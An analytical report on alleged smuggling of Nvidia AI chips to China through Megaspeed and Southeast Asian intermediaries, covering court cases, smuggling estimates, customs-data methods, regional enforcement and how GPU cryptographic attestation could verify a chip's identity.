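Nvidia says it never received a formal warning about Megaspeed. BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter telling it that it needs a license to supply a particular customer. In *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026), an Nvidia spokesperson described the block as voluntary because Megaspeed was neither the subject of such a letter nor on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist. Nvidia also told Bloomberg that it had asked the government whether it needed to cut off Megaspeed and was told it did not.

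The Commerce Department added Megaspeed to the Entity List in late November 2026, along with six companies it considers affiliates in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. US companies now need a license to sell them goods, software or technology, and the government usually denies one (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed*). Listed companies also have trouble getting spare parts. Other sellers can now find Megaspeed by screening their customers against the list. However, the listing came a year after the chips were imported, and it doesn't reveal where they are.

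On November 28, Free Malaysia Today carried Bloomberg's report that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang. The January 2026 easing of export rules covered the older H200 and similar products, so it would not explain the Blackwells. But the chips could have come from many sellers, so someone would have to read their serial numbers and match them with the server makers' records to connect them with Megaspeed.

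The indictment unsealed on December 8 more directly accuses Shao of conspiring with two defendants already charged in the Super Micro case. Scripps News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) describes Shao as an electronics executive. Prosecutors say that Shao paid for servers for Megaspeed and its customers, and coordinated the servers' shipment to China. Inquisitr puts the number at more than 1,000 servers, which would mean over 8,000 GPUs if each server had eight. Megaspeed itself is not a defendant. The indictment appears to be the first time US law enforcement has officially linked the company to smuggling, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*.

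If Shao hid Megaspeed's orders behind his own companies, as prosecutors allege, the sellers would have recorded the sales under other names. Nvidia's staff could have checked every serial number at Megaspeed's sites without learning about those servers. An inspection tests whether a company still has the goods it is known to have bought, so it cannot detect purchases made through someone else.

### Nvidia's answer to the allegations

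In a prepared statement on December 1, Huang said he believed Nvidia had complied with all export rules and had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them. He added that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips. At the Senate hearing two days later, he accepted that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, but said this was hard for Nvidia to control because the smuggling probably came from its "customer's customer's customer".

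That description fits the sales channel in general better than it fits Megaspeed. Megaspeed was a server maker's customer, two steps from Nvidia, but Nvidia had approved it, could see it among the server makers' customers, and had inspected its sites. In November 2026, Megaspeed was still an official Nvidia Cloud Partner. Nvidia could see much less beyond Megaspeed, some of whose own customers had ties to the Chinese military, according to prosecutors.

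Huang's belief is weak evidence about the chips, because the House committee's Republican majority reports that he did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or what checks Nvidia had done. Teter, who was closer to the checks, was more cautious. Asked whether he knew of Megaspeed diverting chips to China, he replied, "I don't think I know that even today", and said nobody had raised a concern about diversion. He may have meant nobody at Nvidia, since the Commerce Department had asked for Nvidia's sales records while investigating diversion.

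Teter also defended Nvidia's inability to say where its chips are by comparing them to Dell laptops and to the Toyota trucks that the Islamic State has used. He said that they have no "inherent tracking mechanism". But Nvidia sent staff to count Megaspeed's GPUs, which Dell doesn't usually do with its customers' laptops, so Nvidia evidently thought it was worth knowing where the GPUs were.

The allegations do not completely contradict Nvidia's position, because Shao could have diverted servers that Nvidia had never associated with Megaspeed while the hardware that Nvidia's staff saw stayed in place. The indictment does not accuse Nvidia or Huang of taking part, and no court has yet tested the claims about Shao.

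### Which questions did the evidence answer?

The table shows what the public evidence from each stage established about the chips.

| Date and evidence | Which chips? | Where were they? | Who held them? | Since when? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023: Nvidia's customer review | None bought yet | Not applicable | Buyer's name known; owner unclear | Not applicable |
| 2024–2025: government checks and Nvidia's count | Not established | Not established for the whole stock | Megaspeed as buyer, but the count was 50,000 short | Not established |
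| Late 2025: Nvidia's site visits | Not every GPU verified | Partly established; some crates stayed closed | Megaspeed at some sites; two operators denied having its hardware | Only the date of each visit |
| November 2025: Malaysian trade records | Model and quantity only | Entered Malaysia | Megaspeed as importer | Month of import |
| November 2026: report on the Shanghai site | Blackwells, not individually identified | Shanghai | Two Chinese companies installed them | Not established |
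| December 2026: indictment | More than 1,000 servers, allegedly | Sent to China, allegedly | Megaspeed and its customers among the recipients, allegedly | Not established |

Megaspeed has announced its own inventory audit to account for all its restricted GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. The auditors could fill some of the gaps in the table by getting serial numbers from the server makers instead of from Megaspeed, opening the crates, and switching on a random sample of the servers. They would also need to know about any orders Shao's companies placed, since Megaspeed's books may not include them.

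## What do trade data and market studies show beyond the court cases?

Prosecutors and reporters built the cases above by investigating particular companies. Other researchers have searched large sets of records, such as customs data and Chinese government contracts, for signs of smuggled chips. They can study routes that no prosecutor has reached, and some have tried to estimate the total number of chips smuggled. Unlike prosecutors, they can't compel anyone to hand over emails or bank statements.

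### Epoch AI's two estimates

Epoch AI's total, equal in computing power to almost 300,000 H100s, includes only chips publicly alleged to have been diverted or gone missing. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) also estimates how much computing power smugglers brought into China by the end of 2025, including shipments that nobody noticed. The central estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents (a B200 counts as about 2.5 and an A100 as about a third), with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

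Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so Epoch estimated the flow at both points.

The *diversion* estimate starts with a list of alleged cases from 2024 and 2025. Epoch discounts them because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It assumes that $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion of servers reached China in the Super Micro case, and zero to 50,000 chips in the Megaspeed case. It then scales up the result to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators and reporters have found about 25% of the total (range 10% to 80%).

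The *resale* estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. Reporters had found 70 to 100 sellers in 2024. Epoch assumed there were between 38 and 150, each selling from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports.

| Estimate (H100-equivalents through 2025) | Median | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
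| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Several cases are in both lists, including a broker called "Mike" who handled 4,800 chips. Epoch doesn't count these chips twice because it averages the two estimates, giving more weight to diversion, instead of adding them. Double counting within one list is still possible. In April 2026, Epoch listed Megaspeed and Company-1, the buyer in the Super Micro case, separately because they appeared to be different companies. The December indictment alleges a link between Megaspeed and two of the Super Micro defendants, so the two entries may include some of the same chips.

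### What the estimate depends on

Those two entries make up about 252,000 of the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents on Epoch's list of diversion cases, or 89%. Both entries are uncertain. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors specify only $510 million in servers that went to China, although they say most of Company-1's orders ended up there. The 50,000 chips missing from Nvidia's count for Megaspeed may have an innocent explanation.

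The detection rate matters even more. Suppose 200,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China. If that is 80% of all smuggling, the total is 250,000. At 25% the total is 800,000, and at 10% it is 2 million. Nobody has measured this rate for chips, so Epoch drew on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It argues that chip smuggling should be easier to detect than some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes the earlier shipments. That is plausible, but a 25% detection rate is still an educated guess.

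The combined range is narrower than either original range because averaging two estimates cancels out some of the error. This works properly only if the errors are independent. The two estimates share several cases and some news reports, so the real uncertainty is probably larger than the combined range.

Other estimates are similar. CNAS estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Their agreement is only weak confirmation, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and Epoch took many of its assumptions about sellers from CNAS. CNAS described its own figure as an extrapolation from known cases.

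### Comparing customs records

Trade statistics can point to smuggling beyond the known cases. When a Malaysian company sends a server to China, Malaysian customs should record an export and Chinese customs an import. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to a September 2026 analysis by Isabel Juniewicz on Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. That would be around 100,000 chips at about $31,000 each, the average in Epoch's figures for the Super Micro case.

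Smuggling could well produce such a gap. A smuggler has reason to lie to Malaysian customs about the goods or their destination, but less reason to lie to Chinese customs, because selling these chips is legal in China.

Honest trade produces gaps too. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporters declare the destination they know about. If a Malaysian factory sells a server to a dealer in Singapore, who sells it to a Chinese company, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Singapore. Some of the servers may not have contained restricted chips. A smuggler who gives both customs services the same false description leaves no gap in the server figures.

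Customs codes are too broad to identify AI chips. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses code 854231 as a stand-in for AI chips and 847180 for servers. But 854231 covers processors and controllers in general, and the world imported $304 billion worth of them in 2023. World Trade Atlas, a site that analyzes the same kind of data, warns that such codes can't separate GPUs from ordinary chips and PCs. The export control number on American paperwork makes this distinction, but it isn't part of the customs code.

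A server's declared price can help show whether it contains AI chips. One declared at $280,000 very likely does, while one declared at $8,000 shouldn't. But a smuggler can declare a false value, and monthly totals may not show the price of each machine.

A sudden increase in trade is even harder to interpret. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia rose from $3.4 million in March 2023 to $402 million in March 2024 and $1.87 billion in March 2025. Malaysia was rapidly building data centers, so exports to it would have risen sharply even if every server had stayed there.

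### Following single shipments

Some customs data list individual shipments, with company names and a short description of the goods. Researchers can search the descriptions for "A100" or "H100", then check whether a company that imported such hardware later exported something similar. Company registers may show that the sender and recipient have the same owner or address.

The investigative group AEOW/INPACT (2025) used trade data to identify six shipments of A100s and H100s, worth $642,060 in total, to two Chinese companies. One trail led through a company called Etron in Vietnam to Suzhou Etron in China, and the shared name suggests the two are connected.

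Each step of this method can fail. The Houston smugglers allegedly described GPUs as adapters, so a search for model names would have missed them. If a freight forwarder is listed as the sender, the record doesn't show the supplier, and a nominee can hide the owner. Even a good match between an import and a later export doesn't prove that both shipments contained the same hardware, because the records describe product types, not individual units.

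### C4ADS and the buyers in China

C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, combined trade data with Chinese government records and company filings. In September, C4ADS (2026) described three ways restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China: purchases by universities and research institutes, transshipment through other Asian countries, and companies whose ownership is hard to trace.

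For the first pathway, it found procurement contracts in which Chinese universities and institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The GPUs were often a small part of a much larger order. C4ADS's July 2026 fact sheet, *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, gives examples. In one, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, awarded a contract for four A100s to a supplier that was not an authorized Nvidia distributor.

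A contract like this shows that a buyer in China could get the chips, but not when or how they entered the country. The A100s could have arrived legally before October 2022. Some examples in the fact sheet are not purchases of AI chips. One is a tender, not yet awarded by the university, for two A800s and ten gaming cards, and another is a hospital contract that lists Nvidia networking equipment but no Nvidia GPUs.

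For the second pathway, C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted GPUs, worth $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The average shipment was worth $268,000, about the price of one AI server. C4ADS counted only chips explicitly named in the documents, so its sample consists of sellers who were careless or saw no need to hide.

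The third pathway is different because an ownership chart can't show that any chip moved. C4ADS gives the example of Megaspeed, whose owners it says may have ties to China. Those possible ties are a reason to examine the company's imports, which C4ADS puts at $4.6 billion.

The 56 chips, enough to fill seven ordinary servers, are far fewer than Epoch's 660,000 H100-equivalents. The two figures are compatible because C4ADS covered only about six months of purchases by public institutions that publish their contracts, and it says its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume. Private Chinese AI companies, presumably the largest buyers, don't publish tenders.

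Procurement records are more useful for finding intermediaries. Costello (2026) of WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, analyzed more than 3,800 military and government records and identified a network of 374 companies. US sellers could screen customers against such a list. The method works only while Chinese buyers name the chips they want in public notices, and they could easily stop.

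### What Singapore can see

Nvidia's sales figures for Singapore are a poor guide to where its chips go. In February 2025, a minister told parliament that Nvidia products physically delivered to Singapore accounted for less than 1% of the company's revenue, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). Nvidia's other sales billed to companies in Singapore did not involve shipments into the country.

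Singapore's main server case began with an anonymous tip. *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) reports that prosecutors accuse three Aperia Group executives of telling Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of servers the group bought between November 2023 and February 2025. The servers went to Singapore companies and then to Malaysia. A fourth defendant, Li Ming, allegedly told Super Micro that the company Luxuriate Your Life would keep its servers and lease them out.

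On November 13, 2026, police brought charges over 917 servers that two other companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial, had acquired from Aperia. The 41 transactions ran from May 2024 to February 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026). At eight GPUs per server, that would have been about 7,300 GPUs. By that date Singapore had charged five people and six companies, and the allegations were unproven.

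The charges are for fraud and related offenses because Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. Lying to Dell about the end user can be fraud wherever the servers end up, so convictions wouldn't prove that the servers reached China. Epoch includes about 15,600 chips from this case in its diversion list. It seems to have calculated this number by dividing the servers' reported value of $390 million by $25,000 per chip.

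Singapore police have had similar trouble tracing servers in their separate Megaspeed inquiry. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), companies exported the servers through Singapore to Malaysia without bringing them into the Singapore market. Police had the companies' declarations, but they needed records from the countries of origin and destination to check them. In July 2025, they asked US authorities for help getting information from Super Micro. They repeated the request several times but had received little by November 2026. American prosecutors were working on their own Super Micro case for part of this time, which may have made them reluctant to share evidence.

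Singapore and the US are setting up a mechanism to help enforce US chip export controls, according to The Star's *Singapore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (2026).

### What Malaysia can see

Malaysia requires a permit for all exports, transshipments and transits of high-performance AI chips of US origin, but still not for imports. The trade ministry (MITI) announced the permit requirement on July 14, 2025, in *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin*.

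The permit rule may also be narrower than it sounds. The ministry based it on a provision that requires 30 days' notice from anyone who knows or suspects that goods will be used for a "restricted activity", which Malaysian law defines as one connected with weapons of mass destruction. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) concludes that, on a plain reading, a company with no reason to suspect such a use doesn't have to give notice. A trader could argue that a sale to a Chinese chatbot developer therefore needs no notice. The ministry evidently disagrees, since it said in November 2026 that companies must first obtain a permit. An individual who knowingly breaks the rule faces up to ten years in prison.

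Officials also lack basic information about who has the chips. Fortune (2025) reported in March of that year that the US had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips. On December 1, 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked the US for a list of importers and told parliament that "we don't even know who are importing these chips" (The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026)).

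Malaysian customs probably has the importers' names, because import declarations include them and Bloomberg managed to analyze Megaspeed's imports from trade records. But it probably can't easily pick out the AI chips among other computers and components. Requiring an import permit for AI chips would solve this for new shipments. The licenses that BIS has required since November should also give the US many of the names Malaysia wants, though not those of companies that imported chips earlier or are exempt.

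Data centers in Malaysia also don't have to disclose who uses their chips, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). People in the industry estimate that about half the country's capacity serves the Chinese market. A Chinese company that rents chips there doesn't need to smuggle them, and Epoch's estimate leaves out this use.

By mid-November 2026, Malaysia was reviewing shipments for illegal re-exports. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said on November 13 that Malaysia had received no formal request from Singapore or the US about Megaspeed, although Singapore had said a day earlier that it sought information from the US and "other destination jurisdictions". Perhaps Singapore approached Malaysia informally.

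### From a total to a rate

Trade and procurement records show buyers inside China, small sellers, and routes with no American exporter, which are mostly absent from the prosecutions. Prosecutors can obtain private messages and payment records, which may show that a particular seller knew where the servers were going. Neither kind of evidence shows what share of exported chips smugglers divert.

The estimated smuggling rate depends on which chips are included in the total. Epoch's range for smuggled computing power works out to between 1% and 7% of the world's stock, with a central figure of 3%. But five large American companies own about 71% of that stock and are unlikely to be selling chips to smugglers. Without their share, the central figure rises to about 10% of the remaining stock. The rate for chips sold through small resellers in Southeast Asia could be much higher still, but nobody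 has published a reliable figure.

Adding up figures from different sources wouldn't give a reliable number of diverted chips either, because the same server might be counted in Company-1's purchases, in the gap between Malaysian and Chinese customs figures, and in a Chinese dealer's stock. Researchers would have to identify individual servers to remove the duplicates, and trade statistics don't include serial numbers.

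## How does a chip prove which chip it is?

Anyone who reads a serial number can copy it. Payment cards used to have the same weakness, because a thief could copy the magnetic stripe. Banks responded by adding a chip that keeps a secret number and uses it to calculate a new code for each payment, so a thief who records one code can't reuse it. AI chips can identify themselves in a similar way.

### Keys and signatures

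The method uses a matched pair of numbers. The *private key* stays secret inside the GPU, and the *public key* can be shared with anyone. The GPU uses its private key to calculate a *signature* for a message. Anyone with the public key can check the signature but can't use that key to create one.

According to Nvidia's introduction to the H100's security features, each H100 has its own 384-bit elliptic-curve key pair. The private key is a random number *d* of up to 116 digits. The public key is a point on a curve, *Q* = *dG*, where *G* is a publicly known fixed point and *dG* means adding *d* copies of *G* together under a special rule for adding points. Computing *Q* from *d* takes a fraction of a second, but nobody has published a practical way to compute *d* from *Q* on today's computers.

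The usual signature scheme for such keys is ECDSA. To sign a message, the GPU first reduces it to a number *z* with a *hash function*, which gives a completely different result if even one character of the message changes. The GPU then picks a new secret number *k* and calculates two values:

*r* = the horizontal coordinate of *kG*

*s* = (*z* + *rd*) / *k*

(The arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by a fixed prime number.) The signature is the pair (*r*, *s*). To check it, the verifier calculates the point

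(*z*/*s*)*G* + (*r*/*s*)*Q*

and sees whether its horizontal coordinate is *r*. For a genuine signature it is, because *Q* = *dG* turns the sum into ((*z* + *rd*)/*s*)*G*, which equals *kG*. Someone who doesn't know *d* has no practical way of finding a pair that passes. If someone alters the message after the GPU has signed it, *z* changes and the check fails.

### Five steps from the factory to the data center

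Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a GPU in the Malaysian data center is one of the 512 in the buyer's order. The procedure begins long before the visit:

1. **Nvidia gives the GPU a private key.** Nvidia burns the key into the GPU's fuses, which are tiny elements that a manufacturer can set once and never reset. It keeps a copy of the public key.
2. **Nvidia signs a certificate.** The *certificate* is a statement that this public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia GPU. The key that signs it has a certificate of its own, signed by a higher key, and so on up to a *root key* at the top. The whole sequence is a *certificate chain*.
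3. **The auditor sends a random number.** The auditor's software generates a new one for each check.
4. **The GPU signs its answer.** The answer contains the random number and a set of *measurements*, which are hashes of the GPU's firmware (its built-in software) and of important settings.
5. **The auditor checks the answer.** This means checking the random number, the signature, the certificate chain and whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates. The auditor also compares the measurements with reference values, which Nvidia publishes for each version of the firmware and driver.

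The signed answer is called an *attestation report*. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists about 30 results that the verifier's software can return, including the GPU's model, its firmware version and whether its debugging functions are on.

The revocation check needs up-to-date information because a valid certificate can later be revoked. Nvidia's *API Documentation* describes an online service that returns "good", "revoked" or "unknown" for each certificate. In its example, a response is valid for one day. Nvidia signs these responses too, and a verifier can include a random number in the request so that nobody can pass off an old response as a current one.

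### Why a copied label or a recorded answer fails

If a diverter sends the real GPU to China and leaves a non-working replica with a copied label in Malaysia, the replica can't sign an inspector's random number.

The diverter might install a cheaper Nvidia GPU instead and put the expensive one's label on it. The cheaper GPU may well have its own valid key and certificate, but that certificate won't match the one on record for the missing GPU.

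The diverter might also have recorded thousands of the real GPU's answers before sending it to China. Each answer contains the random number that the GPU received. If the random numbers are 256 bits long and the diverter has recorded a billion answers, the chance that one of them contains the inspector's new number is less than one in 10^68. Changing the number in an old answer would invalidate its signature.

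The operator's software, which can display a false serial number, also loses most of its ability to mislead. Attestation messages still pass through the operator's server, because the GPU relies on the server's CPU for outside communication. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a working paper with no named author, recommends that the CPU only relay the GPU's signed messages and be unable to produce them. The operator can still block or delay an answer, but can't change it without detection.

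A valid signature doesn't show that the GPU is inside the box in front of the inspector, because the reply could have come from elsewhere on the network. The inspector also needs to do physical checks or measure the reply time.

### What a failed check means

An auditor who tests hundreds of GPUs will probably see some failures at honest companies. The possible results call for different responses:

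| Result | Possible explanations | Sensible next step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No answer | GPU switched off, too old or a replica; operator blocks the request | Ask to see the GPU running |
| Wrong random number | Replayed answer or software fault | Send a new number |
| Invalid signature | Altered or forged answer | Repeat the check, then examine the hardware |
| Certificate chain doesn't lead to Nvidia | Missing file or a GPU that Nvidia never certified | Reinstall the verifier, then examine the hardware |
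| Revoked certificate | Nvidia no longer vouches for the key | Ask Nvidia for the reason |
| Measurements don't match | Old driver, repaired memory or altered firmware | Update the driver and repeat |
| Every check passes, but the key isn't on the buyer's list | Genuine GPU, but not a declared one | Find out who bought it |

Memory repairs have caused attestation to fail on GPUs that nobody had tampered with. Some Hopper GPUs (the generation that includes the H100) can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel and continue working. The repair changes the attestation measurements, and Nvidia warned in an advisory that drivers older than version r550.127.05 don't recognize the change as legitimate.

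An auditor who only wants to identify the GPU can still use such an answer, as long as the signature and certificate are valid. But Nvidia's software also combines all the checks into a single pass-or-fail result. Someone who recorded only that result would put a repaired GPU in the same category as a forged one.

If a GPU's certificate chain fails the revocation check, Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that the user stop using the device or software and get a replacement. Nothing in the guide suggests that revocation disables the GPU. A diverted GPU with a revoked certificate could presumably keep training models for an owner who never asks for attestation.

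### Which chips can do this today?

Nvidia introduced the necessary hardware with Hopper. The H100 has a *root of trust* on the die, meaning protected circuits that anchor its identity. It also has *measured boot*, in which the GPU records measurements of its firmware as it starts. The older V100 could check that its own firmware was authentic, which protects the GPU against corrupted firmware but doesn't give an outsider a signed answer.

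The A100 belongs to the Ampere generation, which came before Hopper. Nvidia gave Ampere GPUs encrypted firmware and other protections, but lists the on-die root of trust and measured boot as new in Hopper. A check in *GPU Claims* seems to contradict this, because it accepts reports from "AMPERE or HOPPER". The Ampere entry may date from a partial forerunner of the system that Nvidia built on Ampere and tested with Microsoft's cloud customers. The list also omits Blackwell, which supports attestation. An auditor should assume that an A100 in an ordinary server can't identify itself in this way.

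The Hopper generation includes the H200, H800 and H20 as well as the H100. Nvidia's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* list the firmware versions that all four need for the relevant security mode. Nvidia designed the H800 and H20 for Chinese customers, so many of the GPUs that entered China lawfully should also have keys.

That security mode is *confidential computing*, which protects a customer's data from the cloud company that runs the server. Nvidia developed attestation so that customers could check a GPU before entrusting it with their data, which makes it awkward to use in inspections for smuggled chips. The server needs a CPU with matching security features, and the operator has to turn the mode on and reset the GPU. To test an H100 that was training a model in ordinary mode, an inspector would have to interrupt the training.

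Blackwell GPUs such as the B200 use the same procedure. Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* describes the process for a single GPU as identical to Hopper's. But Blackwell may be easier to check in practice because it supports attestation through Fleet Intelligence, a service in which a small program on each server sends data about its GPUs to Nvidia's cloud. The service also supports attestation on the newer Vera Rubin generation, but Hopper GPUs get only its other functions. According to a copy of Nvidia's installation guide, this attestation applies to systems outside confidential mode, so the operator shouldn't have to change modes. TechInformed, citing Reuters, describes Blackwell's attestation as stronger than that of Hopper and Ampere.

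AMD has published less about its GPUs. Its 2025 data sheet for the Instinct MI350X advertises "Platform-Level DICE Identity & Attestation" that verifies a GPU's authenticity. (DICE is a standard explained below.) The data sheet doesn't name a public service where an outsider could have a GPU's answer checked, or explain how to obtain the certificates.

AMD does run such a service for its server CPUs. *AMD Key Distribution Service*, a wiki page from the internet standards body IETF, explains that anyone can download a certificate for a specific physical CPU with a specific set of AMD firmware. An auditor could use the certificate to identify the CPU in a server full of A100s, but this wouldn't reveal whether someone had swapped the GPUs.

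| Chip | Can an outsider check its key? | Who provides verification? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia A100 and A800 (Ampere) | Apparently not in ordinary servers | No one |
| Nvidia H100, H200, H800 and H20 (Hopper) | Yes, through confidential computing | Nvidia; Intel for the H100 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | Yes | Nvidia, including Fleet Intelligence; Intel |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin | Yes | Nvidia, including Fleet Intelligence |
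| AMD MI350X | AMD advertises attestation | No public service named |
| AMD server CPUs with SEV-SNP security | Yes, for the CPU only | AMD supplies the certificates |

### Who runs the verification?

Nvidia runs three attestation services. The NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service checks whole reports, another service supplies the reference measurements, and a third provides revocation status. An auditor who doesn't want to send reports to Nvidia can run the checking software locally. The software also works without an internet connection, but the stored revocation data may then be out of date.

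Intel (2026) also offers to check H100s and B200s through its Trust Authority service, along with the security of the virtual machine that uses them. This provides a second check of the report, but the result still depends on Nvidia, which supplies the reference values and decides which certificates to revoke.

Nvidia's terms of use could affect the private auditors that Avellar and Grunewald want BIS to accredit. Nvidia lets users without an enterprise license use its attestation services and software only to develop a confidential computing service. They need a commercial license to include these tools in a paid service. An auditor that charged for inspections would probably need a license or a special arrangement from Nvidia, whose customers it would be checking.

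### The standards behind it

Nvidia didn't invent the whole procedure. Several industry standards cover parts of it:

- **SPDM** (Security Protocol and Data Model) defines the messages with which one device requests certificates, measurements and signed answers from another.
- **DICE** (Device Identifier Composition Engine) describes how a device can derive keys from a built-in secret and a measurement of its first firmware, so that different firmware produces different keys.
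- **IEEE 802.1AR** specifies device identities, with a permanent one from the manufacturer and optional further ones from the owner.
- **Platform certificates** are lists of a computer's components, signed by the computer's manufacturer and tied to a key in the machine.

Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes how the BlueField-3, a network card with its own processors, combines permanent and temporary identities. One certificate is stored in write-protected memory during production. The card generates further certificates each time it starts and signs its measurements with the key for the last one. The temporary certificates lead back to the permanent one, so a verifier can recognize the same card after a restart.

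The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested the supply-chain side of this with manufacturers including Dell, HP, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Intel. The project's guide, *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (SP 1800-34, 2022), covers ordinary laptops, desktops and servers. The manufacturer records each machine's components and signs the record. When the machine arrives, the buyer's staff run software that compares the installed components with the signed record, and they can repeat the comparison while the machine is in use. The project showed that organizations could do this with existing commercial products and free software, and could detect components swapped after the machine left the factory.

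A similar record would be useful for AI servers, but platform certificates usually identify components by manufacturer, model and serial number, and someone could alter a part to report a false number. A server maker could avoid this problem for GPUs by including each GPU's certificate in the list. The standards permit many such choices and don't specify which ones a data center should make for AI verification. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) analyzes existing standards as groundwork for minimum requirements that governments and designers could adopt later.

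### From a key to an invoice

If the GPU in Malaysia passes every check, the auditor knows that it is a genuine B200 with a particular public key. The certificate doesn't identify the buyer, so the auditor needs other records to connect the key to one of the 512 GPUs in the sale. This process is called *binding*.

Most of these are the same records an auditor would use to trace a serial number. Nvidia would only have to add a link between each key and a board's serial number, which it can do because it handles both during production. If Nvidia, the server maker and the seller each signed their records, an auditor could later detect any alteration. But if the server maker had recorded the wrong GPU for a server before signing, the signature would still be valid.

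The attestation report gives only limited help with this. Version 1.0 of Nvidia's results included the GPU's UUID, which software can also read without attestation. Version 3.0 has a "Universal Entity Id" instead. Neither version has a field for the server's serial number, the owner or the country. Version 3.0 does have an optional field for the connections between GPUs and the switch chips that link them. If the results for eight GPUs showed connections to the same switches, that would be evidence that the GPUs were in the same server. Intel's combined check of a GPU and the virtual machine that uses it could also help tie the GPU to a particular computer.

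Rack systems add more keys. Nvidia lists separate signing components in one switch tray for the management controller, a programmable logic chip and the CPU's firmware, among others. A register could store all the keys in a tray as a group. If a later check found only five of the six original keys, someone had probably replaced a component, and the technician should have recorded which one in the repair log. If none matched, it was a different tray.

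Storing the keys would be easy, since each public key takes up about 100 bytes and the keys of ten million GPUs would fit in one gigabyte. Collecting them at the right time is harder. Nvidia and the server maker should record the links before the first sale, while they still have the hardware. If buyers supply the links a year later, a dishonest buyer can enter whichever GPUs it still has. For H100s and B200s already in use, Nvidia may be able to reconstruct the first link from its production records, but only the server makers can say where the boards went next.

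Owners could also add certificates, for example one that links a GPU to their company's inventory. A draft from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data center designs, describes how an owner could put an identity certificate on a device, which could hold certificates from several owners at once. The draft doesn't cover revocation, so owners would need another way to cancel certificates that no longer applied. The BlueField-3 already has space for customers' certificates, but Nvidia doesn't support third-party attestation certificates on the security chips in its switch systems. An owner's certificate is convenient for managing equipment, but to BIS it is just a signed claim by the owner.

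### What the verifier has to trust

A verifier who accepts a valid signature as proof of a chip's identity has to assume that Nvidia certified only real GPUs, that each GPU's private key has stayed secret, and that Nvidia's own signing keys are safe.

Certification takes place partly in factories. For the keys in its switch trays, Nvidia has a root key at the top, an intermediate key at headquarters and a separate signing key for each manufacturing facility. The facility's key signs the certificates of individual devices. If a corrupt employee got the facility to certify a key stored on a laptop, the laptop could pass as an Nvidia device in later signature checks. One safeguard would be to compare the number of certificates the factory issued with the number of devices it made, preferably with someone outside the factory doing the counting.

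Published research on extracting attestation keys suggests that someone with physical access and enough skill may be able to copy a chip's private key. A valid signature from a GPU that a suspected diverter has controlled is therefore strong but not conclusive evidence of its identity.

Nvidia acknowledges a limit of this kind. In the company white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) list the attacks that confidential computing should withstand, including software attacks and basic physical attacks, but they put "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope. That exclusion may be reasonable for a cloud customer who worries about a curious technician. A smuggler is a harder opponent because they own the GPU, can take it to a laboratory and can work on it for as long as necessary.

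The theft of different keys would do very different amounts of damage:

| Stolen key | What the thief could do | What Nvidia could do about it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One GPU's private key | Impersonate that GPU | Revoke one certificate |
| A factory's signing key | Certify any number of fake GPUs under that factory's name | Revoke the factory's certificate and issue new certificates to its genuine GPUs |
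| The root key | Certify fake factories as well as fake GPUs | Replace the root key and have every verifier stop trusting the old one |

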